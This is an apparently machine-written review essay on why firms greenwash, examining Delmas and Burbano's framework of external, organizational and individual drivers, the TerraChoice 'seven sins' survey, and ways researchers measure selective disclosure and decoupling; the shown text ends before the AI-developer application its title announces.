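# Why firms greenwash: the framework of external, organizational and individual drivers, its evidence, and its application to frontier AI developers

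## What is greenwashing?

Greenwashing is communication that gives people an overly favourable view of a company's environmental record or of the environmental merits of what it sells. Newspapers and magazines used the word before scholars did. In *The Means and End of Greenwash*, Lyon and Montgomery (2015) searched the business literature and found the word in academic journals from 1993 on, with 119 papers using it in 2013. They found no consensus on what it covers. Some researchers reserve it for deliberate deceit, while others include any misleading message. Researchers also disagree about whether it covers slogans and pictures as well as statements of fact.

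*The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) begins with a broad definition from TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, which describes greenwashing as misleading consumers about a company's environmental practices or the environmental benefits of a product or service. For their own analysis, Delmas and Burbano define it more narrowly as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about that performance. Neither definition requires intent, and they allow that a firm can greenwash by accident.

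### Products and firms

Their example of product-level greenwashing is LG refrigerators that carried the Energy Star label, which the US government gives to energy-efficient appliances. In 2008, a refrigerator-freezer qualified only if it used at least 20 percent less energy than the federal standard allowed. Ten LG models carried the label because of incorrect measurements. The federal test procedure required testers to disable the ice maker and set every compartment with a temperature control, including the ice bin, to its coldest. LG's testers left out the cold setting, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Reaches Agreement with LG Electronics, USA, On Refrigerator Energy Matter* (2008). LG suspended the models from the programme, offered free modifications in buyers' homes and agreed to pay buyers for the extra electricity over the life of the appliance, up to 14 years.

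The dispute then resumed over the 2008 agreement, which let LG switch off two heaters during testing. In November 2009 the Department of Energy wrote to LG that this had led to "significant underreporting" of energy use, as Courthouse News reported. The department removed the Energy Star label from the models concerned, and a federal court refused to let LG keep using it on about 40,000 refrigerators. Shoppers who trusted the label were misinformed whether or not LG meant to mislead them, and accounts of its intent differ. In 2008 the department described LG's original method as a common way of reading the test procedure, but *$23 Million LG Energy Star Refrigerator Settlement*, by Bursor & Fisher, the law firm that sued on behalf of buyers, says LG disabled the heaters deliberately.

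Delmas and Burbano give General Electric (GE) as an example of firm-level greenwashing. In May 2005 GE launched "Ecomagination", which SourceWatch's *General Electric's Ecomagination Campaign* describes as a $90 million public relations and advertising campaign. During the campaign, GE was also arguing with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about smog from locomotives. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in February 2007 that the EPA wanted to limit nitrogen oxides to 1.3 grams per horsepower-hour, while GE wanted a limit of 1.9. GE replied the same day that the press had mischaracterized a routine technical discussion (General Electric, 2007). It said it supported nearly all of the coming rule but thought a 65 percent cut was more sustainable over a locomotive's life than the EPA's 75 percent.

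Both accounts fit the same numbers. The limit then in force was 5.5 grams, so GE was accepting a much tighter rule than the existing one while lobbying for a looser rule than the agency proposed. The company's wider record is also mixed. GE kept serving the coal and oil industries while expanding its output of wind turbines, solar inverters and other cleaner technology, as the sustainability news site Trellis noted in a retrospective. Judging GE therefore depends on how one weighs its cleaner products against its lobbying, whereas an energy label can be checked against a fixed standard.

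### Four kinds of firm

Delmas and Burbano sort firms by their environmental performance and by whether they communicate positively about it. They call poor performers "brown" and good performers "green", and they call firms that advertise their performance "vocal" and firms that do not "silent".

| | Bad performance (brown) | Good performance (green) |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive communication (vocal)** | Greenwashing firm | Vocal green firm |
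| **No communication (silent)** | Silent brown firm | Silent green firm |

Both dimensions are matters of degree, but Delmas and Burbano split each in two for simplicity. They leave out a row for negative communication because they think a firm would only hurt itself by advertising a bad record. That is a little hasty, since they later praise the chief executive of Wal-Mart for telling an audience in 2008, "We're not green." Green firms may also have reason to stay silent. Lyon and Montgomery cite research showing that companies sometimes understate their environmental work when profits fall, so that investors will not think they are wasting money.

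A firm can enter the greenwashing quadrant by two routes. A vocal green firm can let its performance slip while its advertising stays the same, as when a manufacturer keeps advertising low emissions after its emissions have risen. Or a silent brown firm can start to promote its environmental performance. Delmas and Burbano study the second route because, they argue, management scholars had already written a great deal about why firms pollute, and a manager can change what a firm says much sooner than what it does. They therefore take the firm's poor performance as given, and their "drivers" are the conditions that lead it to speak well of itself.

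A firm can stop greenwashing by the same two routes. It can improve its environmental performance, or it can stop making positive claims about it and become a silent brown firm. The second route reduces greenwashing but leaves pollution unchanged.

Lyon and Montgomery object that it may be impossible to add up everything a company does to the environment and call the total good or bad, or to do the same for everything it says, as the typology requires. GE shows why this objection has force. The objection does not invalidate the typology, but anyone who wants to count greenwashing firms must first choose a measure of environmental performance, and different measures will classify different firms as brown.

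### Selective disclosure and decoupling

Much of the research on greenwashing studies one of two related ideas. One is selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable facts while withholding unfavourable ones. Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash* presents an economic model of it, in which an activist may audit a firm and penalize it for revealing only the good side of its record. Lyon and Montgomery give the example of a claim that electric hand driers "save trees from being used for paper towels". That may be true, but it leaves out the electricity the driers use. The same thing happens on a larger scale in corporate reporting. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) describes companies that report many environmental indicators of little consequence and omit the ones that matter, so a long report can leave a more favourable impression than a short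 one.

Lyon and Montgomery explain why readers often cannot counter selective disclosure by assuming that every omission hides bad news. If outsiders do not know whether a firm has measured its water pollution, for example, its silence may mean only that it has no figures. Readers cannot safely assume the worst, and the good news the firm does publish raises their opinion of it.

A brown firm that discloses selectively is greenwashing under the 2011 definition. A green firm can also disclose selectively, by hiding the one bad number in a good overall record, but the definition doesn't cover this. A brown firm can greenwash without disclosing anything. For example, Shell once used a picture of flowers growing out of a smokestack, which contains no fact to check.

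Decoupling is a gap between an organization's policies or statements and its actions. Lyon and Montgomery trace the idea to organization theory from the 1970s, which held that organizations need outsiders' approval, so they adopt the structures outsiders expect while operating much as before. The standard example is a sustainability department with too few staff and no influence. Promises can also be decoupled from conduct. General Motors had goals for electric vehicles, yet it spent $20 million in 2025 on lobbying that helped overturn federal and state rules on vehicle emissions and fuel efficiency, according to Trellis' *Why General Motors lobbied against its own EV goals* (2026).

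Decoupling also overlaps with the 2011 definition, because a green promise is positive communication, and a brown firm that makes one and ignores it is greenwashing. But detecting decoupling means comparing a firm's conduct with its own words, whereas the 2011 definition depends on the firm's environmental performance. A company might break an ambitious promise and still pollute less than its rivals. It is also possible to keep a promise and do no good, if the promised measure does not work. Lyon and Montgomery give the example of firms that adopt biofuels to slow global warming when it is unclear that biofuels help.

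Promises about the distant future are even harder to classify as greenwashing or not, because nobody can yet compare them with what the company does. They now make up much of what companies say. The Erb Institute's *Are companies’ ESG and net zero commitments a form of greenwashing?* reports that more than a third of the world's largest companies have made net-zero commitments, which are pledges to cut their net greenhouse gas emissions to zero. *No End in Sight?* (Montgomery, Lyon and Barg, 2024) observes that research has shifted in response, from fixed claims about products and records towards the stories firms tell about their future.

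### The TerraChoice survey

The statistic that made greenwashing look nearly universal came from a TerraChoice survey of products in shops. In November 2008 and January 2009, TerraChoice sent researchers into 24 large stores in the United States and Canada to record every product that made an environmental claim. They found 2,219 products making 4,996 claims. TerraChoice checked the claims against official guidelines on green marketing and an international standard for environmental labels, then sorted the failures into seven "sins".

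| Sin | What counts as committing it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trade-off | Calling a product green on a narrow set of attributes | Paper from a well-managed forest, with nothing on the mill's energy use or pollution |
| No proof | Offering no accessible evidence or reliable certification | Tissues with an unsupported recycled percentage |
| Vagueness | Using words too broad to have a clear meaning | "All-natural" |
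| Worshiping false labels | Implying an outside endorsement that does not exist | A home-made seal reading "this product fights global warming" |
| Irrelevance | Stating something true but useless to the buyer | "CFC-free", when the law bans CFCs |
| Lesser of two evils | Praising a product within a harmful category | Organic cigarettes |
| Fibbing | Stating something false | A false claim to Energy Star certification |

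Delmas and Burbano report that over 95 percent of the products committed at least one sin. TerraChoice's *The Seven Sins of Greenwashing* (2009) puts the figure at over 98 percent, with only 25 products free of sin. The "over 95 percent" figure comes from the following year's survey.

The figure is so high largely because of how the test worked. The researchers recorded only products that made green claims. One fault in any claim was enough to fail a product, and the average product made more than two claims. Most importantly, a true claim could still fail. Forty-nine toys and baby products claimed to contain no bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics. None offered verification, so TerraChoice failed all 49 without having to show that any of them contained the chemical. Outright falsehood was the rarest sin, rounding to 0 percent of products in the United States and 1 percent in Canada.

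The results also depended on TerraChoice's judgement. The hidden trade-off was the most common sin in the 2009 report, found in 71.3 percent of products, but in only 27.4 percent a year later. TerraChoice's *The Sins of Greenwashing* (2010) attributes at least part of the fall to a change in how the firm defined and applied the category. The overall failure rate hardly changed, because a product without one sin usually had another. TerraChoice also had a commercial interest in the subject. It sold advice on green marketing, and its 2009 report promoted EcoLogo, one of the 14 labels it accepted as legitimate.

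The TerraChoice survey is good evidence that companies wrote green claims carelessly in 2009, but poor evidence that they lied. It also does not show how many firms fit the two-by-two's definition of greenwashing, because TerraChoice tested the wording on packages and did not measure the manufacturers' environmental performance.

### Why talk at all?

Making a green claim costs less than building a cleaner factory and takes far less time. The market for green products also looked large. Delmas and Burbano cite an estimate that consumers spent $230 billion on green products and services in 2009, and a forecast that this would reach $845 billion by 2015. Based on these incentives alone, we would expect every firm with poor environmental performance to advertise its concern for the environment.

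A firm that makes a claim gives its critics something to disprove, and being caught can be expensive. LG paid for repairs and electricity, lost the use of a valuable label and then faced a class action covering 130,000 buyers. Honda settled a suit over the stated fuel efficiency of a hybrid car. Activists organized a boycott of the energy company Green Mountain for selling power from polluting combustion as "green energy". A brown firm that keeps quiet avoids these risks but gives up the customers and investors a claim might have won.

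Some brown firms risk greenwashing, while others stay silent. Delmas and Burbano look for the reasons in outside pressures on the firm, the way the firm works, and the biases of the managers who decide what it will say.

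## What does the framework say causes greenwashing?

In their *California Management Review* article, Delmas and Burbano collected factors that earlier researchers had found to influence firms or people in other settings, and argued that the same factors should influence what firms with poor environmental performance say about themselves. For pressures outside the firm, they drew on institutional theory, which explains how laws, social norms and shared assumptions shape the practices organizations adopt. For the firm itself, they used research on how organizations handle ethics, knowledge and change. For managers, they used psychology and behavioural economics.

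Delmas and Burbano give many examples but test nothing, and some of the examples have little to do with green claims. As support for the idea that bad incentives lead to greenwashing, they cite Eastern Airlines, which was indicted in 1990 on charges of falsifying maintenance records. Some observers blamed the airline's practice of rewarding punctuality and punishing delay. Similar incentives could plausibly make a marketing department careless about green claims, but the Eastern case is not evidence that they do. Their example of slow organizational change is Bob Dudley, who became chief executive of BP after the Macondo well explosion. The press accused him of talking about safety without improving it. Delmas and Burbano say only that BP's routines may have delayed changes he meant to make.

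Burbano (2015) reprinted the article as the last chapter of her doctoral dissertation, *Three Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*. The first two chapters use data from three field experiments with online workers and from 200 large American law firms. The greenwashing chapter proposes a framework without data of its own, so each driver in it is a hypothesis.

### The drivers

Delmas and Burbano's diagram of the drivers has twelve boxes. The table below has thirteen rows because it splits the box that holds both incentives and ethical climate, as a firm could have sensible incentives and a bad climate. The mechanisms come from Delmas and Burbano, who do not say what evidence would refute each one, but most of them imply a test. All the tests concern brown firms.

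| Level | Driver | Claimed mechanism | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| External, non-market | Lax and uncertain regulation | Punishment is unlikely, so a claim carries little risk | Firms make as many green claims under strict enforcement as under lax enforcement |
| External, non-market | Monitoring by activists and the media | The threat of exposure deters claims, so weak monitoring permits them | Firms under close scrutiny make as many claims as firms that nobody watches |
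| External, market | Consumer demand | Green claims win customers | Firms with environmentally minded customers make no more claims than other firms |
| External, market | Investor demand | Green claims attract funds that consider environmental records | Claims do not increase as such funds grow |
| External, market | Competitive pressure | Firms copy rivals for fear of falling behind | A firm's claims do not increase after its rivals start making them |
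| Organizational | Firm characteristics | Size, industry and profits alter what a claim earns and what exposure costs | Firms of every size, industry and level of profit make claims at the same rate |
| Organizational | Incentives | Rewards for green publicity lead staff to skip checks | Firms that reward green publicity make no more claims than firms that do not |
| Organizational | Ethical climate | Where self-interest is the norm, staff have less reason to object to a misleading claim | Firms with self-interested climates make no more claims than firms with principled ones |
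| Organizational | Poor internal communication | Marketing staff do not know what product staff know | Firms overstate their products just as often when the two departments confer closely |
| Organizational | Organizational inertia | Leaders announce changes that the firm is slow to make | Large, old firms carry out green promises as fast as small, new ones |
| Individual | Optimistic bias | Managers overrate the gains and underrate the chance of exposure | Managers who make claims judge the odds as accurately as managers who stay silent |
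| Individual | Narrow decision framing | Managers ignore what a claim will require or cost later | Prompting managers to consider later costs does not change their decisions |
| Individual | Hyperbolic discounting | Managers make a claim now, plan to improve later, then postpone the improvement | Managers who make claims carry out the planned improvements on time |

The hypothesis about firm characteristics is the least specific of these. A large consumer brand gains more from looking green than a small supplier of machine parts does, but activists and reporters also watch it more closely. High profits make a scandal easier to survive. Delmas and Burbano do not say which effect is larger, so almost any relationship between firm size and greenwashing would fit their hypothesis.

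The framework includes monitoring among the drivers even though it works against greenwashing. Delmas and Burbano thought that social media had made it easier for activists to expose firms' false claims, and that growing public interest in the environment was making activists more powerful. They also thought monitoring did little to restrain firms without legal backing, because activists can damage a firm's reputation but cannot fine it.

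The more people want to buy from and invest in clean companies, the more a polluting company gains by passing for a clean one.

### How the levels connect

Delmas and Burbano add organizational and individual drivers to the external ones partly to explain why companies that face the same regulations adopt different strategies. In their account, outside pressures create the temptation to greenwash, and the firm's traits and its managers' judgement determine how it responds.

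In the framework, regulation is the key driver of greenwashing. Weak regulation encourages it directly by making punishment unlikely. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, had brought few cases over environmental claims. Weak regulation also encourages greenwashing indirectly, by leaving customers, investors and managers short of reliable information. The US government required firms to disclose little about their environmental practices, so customers and investors had few facts to check claims against. Words such as "biodegradable" had no settled meaning, and managers could not easily predict which uses of them the FTC would challenge.

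This uncertainty connects the external drivers to the individual ones. Psychologists and behavioural economists contend that people's biases affect their decisions more when information is scarce or unreliable. If so, a manager who cannot find out how likely punishment is is more likely to believe what suits her. Weak regulation also affects the organization, because a company that expects no penalty for a false claim has little reason to make its marketing staff check with its engineers, or to rewrite a bonus scheme that rewards green publicity.

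Delmas and Burbano describe organizational traits as both "moderating" and "mediating" a firm's response to outside pressure. A trait moderates a pressure if it changes how strongly the firm reacts to it. For example, a strict code of conduct might stop one firm from exploiting a consumer trend that tempts its rival. A trait mediates a pressure if the pressure changes the trait, which then changes the firm's behaviour. For example, weak regulation might lead a company to neglect its internal checks, and that neglect might lead to false claims. A researcher could test moderation by comparing how firms with different codes respond to the same law. To test mediation, she would have to show that the law changed the firms' internal checks and that this change altered their claims.

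Organizational drivers can also influence individual ones. Incentives can counteract narrow framing, because a manager whose performance review covers several years has a reason to think beyond the current campaign. Greenwashing can also affect the market that encourages it. Delmas and Burbano warn that if false claims go unchecked, consumers may become cynical about all green claims and the market for green products may shrink. That would hurt honest firms. It should also reduce the reward for further false claims, a consequence they do not discuss.

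The framework has so many interacting parts that it can fit almost any single case. Researchers can attribute greenwashing under strict regulation to managers' optimism, for example, and silence under lax regulation to a firm's culture. Case studies therefore cannot refute the framework as a whole, so researchers have to test its links separately by comparing many firms.

### The arithmetic of a claim

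Delmas and Burbano discuss the expected benefits and costs of green claims without putting numbers on them. Suppose a green claim would earn a brown firm $2 million, exposure would cost it $30 million, and the chance of exposure is 10 percent. The expected loss is $3 million, which is more than the claim would earn, so a manager who knows the odds stays silent.

Now suppose the manager is optimistic and believes exposure is half as likely as it really is. She expects to lose 5 percent of $30 million, or $1.5 million, and makes the claim. If stricter enforcement then doubles the true chance to 20 percent, it deters her despite her unchanged bias, because she now puts the chance at 10 percent and expects to lose $3 million.

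Other drivers change other parts of the sum.

| Situation | Gain she expects | Loss she expects | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager knows the odds | $2 million | 10% of $30 million = $3 million | Silence |
| Manager halves the odds | $2 million | 5% of $30 million = $1.5 million | Claim |
| True chance doubles, manager still halves it | $2 million | 10% of $30 million = $3 million | Silence |
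| Consumer demand doubles the gain, manager knows the odds | $4 million | 10% of $30 million = $3 million | Claim |
| Manager gets full credit for the gain but answers for only a third of any loss | $2 million | 10% of $10 million = $1 million | Claim |
| Manager wrongly believes the claim is true, so expects no exposure | $2 million | $0 | Claim |

A manager who knows the true chance of exposure makes the claim whenever that chance is below 6.7 percent, because $2 million is 6.7 percent of $30 million. An optimistic manager who thinks the chance is half what it really is makes the claim whenever the true chance is below 13.3 percent. Her optimism therefore changes the decision only when the true chance is between 6.7 and 13.3 percent. If it were 3 percent, both managers would make the claim, so correcting her estimate would not prevent it.

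This complicates Delmas and Burbano's argument that weak regulation makes biases matter more. Uncertainty about enforcement may well make a manager's errors larger. But where exposure is very rare, even a manager who judges the risk accurately has reason to greenwash, so bias isn't needed to explain the decision. Biases should matter most where enforcement is strong enough to deter an unbiased manager but too weak to deter an optimistic one.

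In this example, better information could also deter greenwashing without more enforcement. Suppose the true chance stays at 10 percent, but the regulator explains its policy clearly enough that the optimistic manager raises her estimate from 5 percent to 8 percent. She now expects to lose $2.4 million and stays silent.

These calculations assume that a manager cares only about the average outcome. If a $30 million loss would bankrupt a firm, it might stay silent even when the odds of that loss are much lower. A firm already close to bankruptcy might take the gamble at higher odds.

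### Holding performance fixed

Delmas and Burbano hold a firm's environmental performance fixed. This makes sense for an advertising campaign that the firm plans and runs within a few months, but it is harder to defend over longer periods, when outside pressure may change the firm's performance as well as its claims.

The framework's example of competitive pressure is the bank UBS, which adopted a more progressive climate change policy after an internal report found that it lagged behind its competitors in making public commitments. The case is meant to show that firms talk about green practices for fear of falling behind. But a new policy might also change how a bank lends and invests, in which case competition would have improved its environmental performance.

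Organizational inertia and hyperbolic discounting fit even less well with the model's assumption that performance is given from the start, because they explain why performance fails to catch up with a promise. Suppose a chief executive announces a cut in emissions and means it, but the company's routines prevent the cut, or she keeps postponing the expense. Her claim becomes misleading because performance doesn't change as she expected.

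Treating a firm's environmental performance as fixed also rules out the possibility that greenwashing itself leads to improvement. *Greening the Greenwashers* proposes several ways this could happen. For example, false claims might make green behaviour seem normal, or a greenwashing scandal might give outsiders a means of holding the company to account. In *Perspectives on symbolic corporate environmentalism* (2014), the management scholar Frances Bowen similarly argues that even a largely symbolic programme can change employees' attitudes or lead a firm to collect environmental information that it later uses. She quotes the organization theorists Martha Feldman and James March: "It is not easy to be a stable hypocrite." *Greening the Greenwashers* relies on conceptual reasoning, so it establishes only that the effect is possible. If the effect is common, though, a policy that silences brown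 firms could remove a pressure on them to improve.

### Brown firms and green firms

One drawback of dividing firms into brown and green is that it groups honest brown firms with dishonest ones. A heavy polluter that truthfully advertises a 5 percent cut in its emissions combines poor performance with positive communication, and so does one that invents the cut. But some drivers affect the two firms differently. Strict enforcement of a law against misleading claims should deter the false claim but not the true one, while consumer demand should encourage both.

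The division also doesn't show how much a firm exaggerates. A firm just below the line between brown and green that calls itself "greener than before" falls in the same quadrant as the worst polluter in its industry calling itself a leader. A driver such as weak regulation probably influences how far firms exaggerate as well as whether they speak, but the two-by-two includes only whether they speak.

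The market drivers should lead green firms to advertise too, since they also want customers and investors and watch their rivals. A researcher who studied only brown firms and found that their green claims rise with consumer demand might therefore have found a cause of environmental advertising in general. To show that demand encourages greenwashing in particular, the researcher would also need to know how green firms respond to the same demand.

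### Deliberate and accidental greenwashing

Delmas and Burbano's model covers both deliberate and accidental greenwashing. They do not defend this choice separately, but it follows from their definition, which does not require intent. They call accidental cases "inadvertent greenwashing", such as when a marketing department overstates a product's merits because of a misunderstanding with product development. Including these cases is practical because outsiders can check a claim against the facts much more easily than they can establish what a manager was thinking.

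Lyon and Montgomery agree that greenwashing need not be deliberate, but they give a different reason. People interpret a message using their own assumptions and may infer too much even from a carefully limited claim. A buyer who learns that a company's food is organic may assume the company also uses renewable energy. None of the thirteen drivers covers this kind of accident, because they all concern the firm's decision to speak rather than how its audience interprets what it says.

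In *After greenwashing* (2014), Bowen criticizes most academic definitions for implying that someone in the firm decides to greenwash. Drawing on the management theorist Henry Mintzberg, she argues that some strategies emerge from a pattern of actions that nobody planned as a whole. For example, a middle manager promotes a pet project, a local office reacts to a local complaint, and the company's claims stop matching its conduct without anyone choosing that result. She understands why scholars and activists assume a deliberate choice, since activists need someone to blame and economists study decisions and so look for a decision-maker.

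Bowen's example is the bank HSBC, which announced in 2011 that it would stop being carbon neutral. HSBC said the market for carbon offsets (credits that companies buy to compensate for their emissions) had not developed as it expected when it made the commitment in 2005. Bowen uses the case to show how outside events can create a gap between a company's words and actions. But the explanation is HSBC's own, and the bank might have said the same thing if it had only wanted to cut costs.

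Bowen's criticism applies only partly to Delmas and Burbano, and Delmas endorsed Bowen's book. The definitions Bowen quotes as assuming intent come from other scholars, and she cites Delmas and Burbano when she lists the causes of unintended gaps, including managers' biases and poor implementation. But *Perspectives on symbolic corporate environmentalism* groups them with researchers who classify firms by what managers intentionally invest in. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Bowen reserves "greenwashing" for deliberate manipulation and calls the wider subject "symbolic corporate environmentalism", meaning the shared meanings that surround any change managers describe as environmental. What Delmas and Burbano call inadvertent greenwashing is, in Bowen's terms, an unintended symbolic gap.

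The harder problem with the 2011 model is that its drivers explain several different kinds of behaviour that all leave a firm in the same quadrant. Delmas and Burbano classify greenwashing as unethical behaviour so that they can bring in research on ethical climate. That label fits a manager who knows a claim is false, or suspects it and doesn't check, much better than it fits a copywriter who received the wrong figure from the factory. Poor internal communication explains the copywriter's mistake but not the manager's lie. Inertia and hyperbolic discounting describe someone who makes a sincere promise and fails to keep it.

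In the arithmetic above, doubling the chance of exposure stops the optimistic manager from making the claim, but it has no immediate effect on the manager who believes the claim is true, because she expects no exposure at all. Stricter enforcement can still affect her indirectly by persuading her employer to check claims before publishing them, but only if the company responds as Delmas and Burbano predict.

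Another of Bowen's objections applies more directly to Delmas and Burbano, whose phrase "the intersection of two firm behaviours" she quotes as an example of assuming that greenwashing starts with companies. Governments and campaigning organizations can also give false reassurance. At the Rio+20 environmental summit in 2012, the conservation group WWF dismissed the official negotiations as lacking serious content, but in the same press release it praised a declaration on "natural capital" by governments, banks, investors and large companies. The declaration's organizers had assured signatories that they would not have to report or disclose anything more. Delmas and Burbano's framework includes groups like WWF only as watchdogs, so it cannot explain a case in which one of them helps to make a weak promise look respectable.

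### Proposed remedies

Delmas and Burbano consider stricter, enforced regulation the most direct remedy for greenwashing, but they did not expect it soon. Regulators would first have to decide what counts as green, and strict rules might discourage useful claims as well as false ones. Delmas and Burbano therefore recommend steps that managers, policymakers and campaigners can take while regulation is weak.

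Delmas and Burbano propose three groups of measures. The first would make environmental performance easier to see, through mandatory annual reporting and more reliable product labels. The second would spread knowledge about greenwashing by having campaigners publicize cases and the FTC state more explicitly which claims it considers illegal. The third would change how companies work. Managers would centralize decisions about environmental communication, make product staff share data with publicity staff, train employees in ethics, and stop rewarding marketers for the number of green messages they produce. They would also reward employees who report misleading claims and penalize those who contribute to them.

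Mandatory reporting would require a new law, so it fits poorly in a programme for a period without new regulation. It would also need independent audits, because Delmas and Burbano point out that firms would otherwise be tempted to lie in their reports. More labels could also cause problems, because buyers who cannot tell labels apart are easily misled by imitations. SC Johnson, for example, settled lawsuits over its "Greenlist" logo, which it had put on products that met its own internal standards.

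Delmas and Burbano cite Patagonia, the clothing company, as a model of voluntary openness because it published the environmental damage caused by its products alongside the improvements. Its sales rose from $270 million to $315 million in 2008, the year it started doing this. A company can therefore admit its faults and still grow, but one company's sales in one year are not enough to tell whether the admissions helped. Patagonia also already had a reputation for environmental concern. A brown firm that published similar information might lose customers, which is why they want disclosure to be compulsory where possible.

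## How is greenwashing measured, and what can the studies show?

To test whether weak regulation or an optimistic manager leads to greenwashing, researchers need to measure how much each firm greenwashes, usually across thousands of firms. Firms don't report their own greenwashing, so researchers estimate it from what firms disclose, how rating agencies score them, and what journalists and regulators have caught them doing.

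In *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing*, Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger had found 111 studies by February 2024 that measured greenwashing with existing data, 61 of which were published after 2022. Most of the 111 look for decoupling, and a smaller group look for selective disclosure.

### Measuring selective disclosure

The most widely used measure of selective disclosure compares how many facts a firm publishes with how much those facts matter. Marquis and Toffel built it in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, using data from Trucost, a company that estimates the environmental damage firms cause. The paper is an early version of an article they published with Yanhua Zhou in 2016.

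Trucost tracks more than 700 environmental indicators, including water use and emissions of particular pollutants, and determines which apply to a firm from the industries it operates in. The firm's absolute disclosure ratio is the share of those indicators for which it publishes a worldwide figure. A statement that the firm releases arsenic, without a quantity, does not count.

Trucost then estimates the damage behind each indicator. It multiplies the firm's revenue in each industry by the typical pollution per dollar in that industry, and multiplies the result by a cost to society, such as $31 for a ton of greenhouse gas. The share of the total damage that comes from the indicators the firm has published is its weighted disclosure ratio. The score is the difference between the two:

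Selective disclosure = (indicators disclosed ÷ relevant indicators) − (damage from disclosed indicators ÷ total damage)

Suppose a firm has four relevant indicators and publishes three, but the one it leaves out accounts for 80 percent of its damage. Its absolute ratio is 0.75 and its weighted ratio is 0.20, so its score is 0.75 − 0.20, or 0.55. If it had published only that fourth indicator, its score would have been 0.25 − 0.80, or −0.55. A positive score means the firm looks more open than it is. Scores can approach 1 or −1.

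The formula gives sensible results in both cases and matches the draft's worked examples, apart from an error in one footnote. The footnote gives a low score to a mining company that reports most of its pollutants but omits arsenic and cyanide, whereas the formula would give it a high score.

A score of zero is harder to interpret because a firm that publishes everything (1 − 1) and a firm that publishes nothing (0 − 0) both receive it. Marquis and Toffel got nearly the same results when they reran their analysis without the firms that published nothing, but anyone reading a single firm's zero would still need to know which of the two it was.

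The average score for the 4,750 large companies in their data, which cover 2004 to 2007, was −0.10, meaning these companies were on average slightly more likely to publish the damaging figures than the harmless ones. That doesn't necessarily make them candid. Suppose a cement maker and a food company each publish only their greenhouse gas emissions, out of ten relevant indicators. If emissions cause 90 percent of the cement maker's damage and 30 percent of the food company's, their scores are −0.80 and −0.20, even though they disclosed the same thing. Marquis and Toffel adjusted for broad industry, which should remove part of this difference.

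Lublóy and colleagues consider the measure reliable for communication but object that it covers nothing else. If a firm halved all its pollution and went on publishing the same indicators, its score would not change. The score therefore cannot separate brown firms from green ones, which the 2011 definition requires. It also includes no check on the published figures, so a firm that understates its emissions gets as much credit as one that reports them correctly.

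Ten studies of Chinese firms use a different measure, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Researchers check a company's reports for 20 topics they ought to cover, then judge whether each covered topic gets verifiable detail or only general description. They calculate the percentage of topics missing and the percentage of covered topics described only in general terms, then multiply the two and take the square root. If a firm covers 12 topics, nine of them only in general terms, the percentages are 40 and 75, and the overall score is about 55.

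This formula gives misleading scores at both extremes. A firm that covers all 20 topics in empty phrases scores zero because it omits none of them. A firm that covers one topic vaguely and ignores the other 19 scores 97, although a brown firm that says so little is close to silent in the terms of the two-by-two.

### Measuring decoupling

The most common measure, used in 30 of the 111 studies, comes from Yu, Luu and Chen (2020). It compares how much a firm discloses about environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters with how well it performs on them. The disclosure score comes from Bloomberg, the financial data company, and the performance score from a rating agency, originally Asset4.

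The two scores have different averages and spreads, so Yu, Luu and Chen standardize them. They take a firm's score, subtract the sample average and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely firms differ. The greenwashing score is standardized disclosure minus standardized performance:

Greenwashing = (disclosure − average disclosure) ÷ standard deviation of disclosure − (performance − average performance) ÷ standard deviation of performance

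Suppose disclosure averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and performance averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20. Four invented firms would score as follows.

| Firm | Disclosure (standardized) | Performance (standardized) | Greenwashing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 (+1.5) | 50 (−0.5) | +2.0 |
| B | 65 (+2.5) | 80 (+1.0) | +1.5 |
| C | 35 (−0.5) | 20 (−2.0) | +1.5 |
| D | 30 (−1.0) | 70 (+0.5) | −1.5 |

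Yu, Luu and Chen interpret a positive score as greenwashing. Firm A fits that interpretation because it discloses more than average and performs worse than average. Firms B and C don't fit. B performs well and discloses a lot, so Delmas and Burbano would class it as a vocal green firm. C performs terribly but discloses little, which would make it a silent brown firm in their terms.

A deeper problem with the disclosure half of the score is that Bloomberg counts how much data a firm publishes, whether or not the data make the firm look good. A polluter that published all its unfavorable data would therefore raise both its disclosure score and its greenwashing score. Patagonia's decision to publish the damage its products cause would also count against it.

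The formula also makes the scores in any sample average zero. If every firm began to exaggerate twice as much, the average would still be zero. The measure can therefore rank firms, but it can't show how common greenwashing is or whether it is increasing.

Lublóy and colleagues find several further faults, and they report that later researchers copied most of them:

- **Industries.** Yu, Luu and Chen call their score "peer-relative", but the peers are the whole sample. If firm A is an oil company, and oil companies average 55 for disclosure and 50 for performance, it is entirely typical of its industry and would score zero against its real peers. Yu, Luu and Chen subtracted industry averages later in their analysis. Lublóy and colleagues would standardize within each industry from the start, as only two of the 30 studies do, although 22 adjust for industry in their statistical models.
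- **Weights.** Asset4 gives each topic a weight that suits the industry. Yu, Luu and Chen replaced these weights with the ones behind the disclosure score, to make the two halves comparable. The reviewers would have done the reverse and kept the industry weights. Only six of the 30 studies mention matching the weights at all.
- **Ratings.** Agencies disagree about which topics to cover, how to measure them and how much each should count. If another agency gave firm A 90 for performance instead of 50, with the same average and spread, its greenwashing score would fall from 2.0 to zero.

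They also point out that Yu, Luu and Chen divide both scores by 100 before standardizing them, which has no effect on the result.

In another 27 studies, researchers measure decoupling by reading what companies write. Some count environmental words in annual reports, while others score each report for commitments that lack evidence. They then compare the result with a rating, spending on clean technology or actual emissions. This takes far more work than counting data points, but it gets closer to what people ordinarily mean by a green claim. The weakest studies take both halves of the comparison from the same report, treating a precise description of an environmental measure as proof that the firm took it.

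### Counting recorded incidents

The measures discussed so far all identify firms that might be greenwashing. Only nine studies in the review start from something a firm actually did. Du (2015), for example, used a list of greenwashing companies that the Chinese newspaper *Southern Weekly* publishes each year, which had only nine companies in 2022. Xia and colleagues (2023) compared company reports with official records of environmental penalties to find firms that had left out their own. This test is clear, but it works only where firms can omit penalties without consequences.

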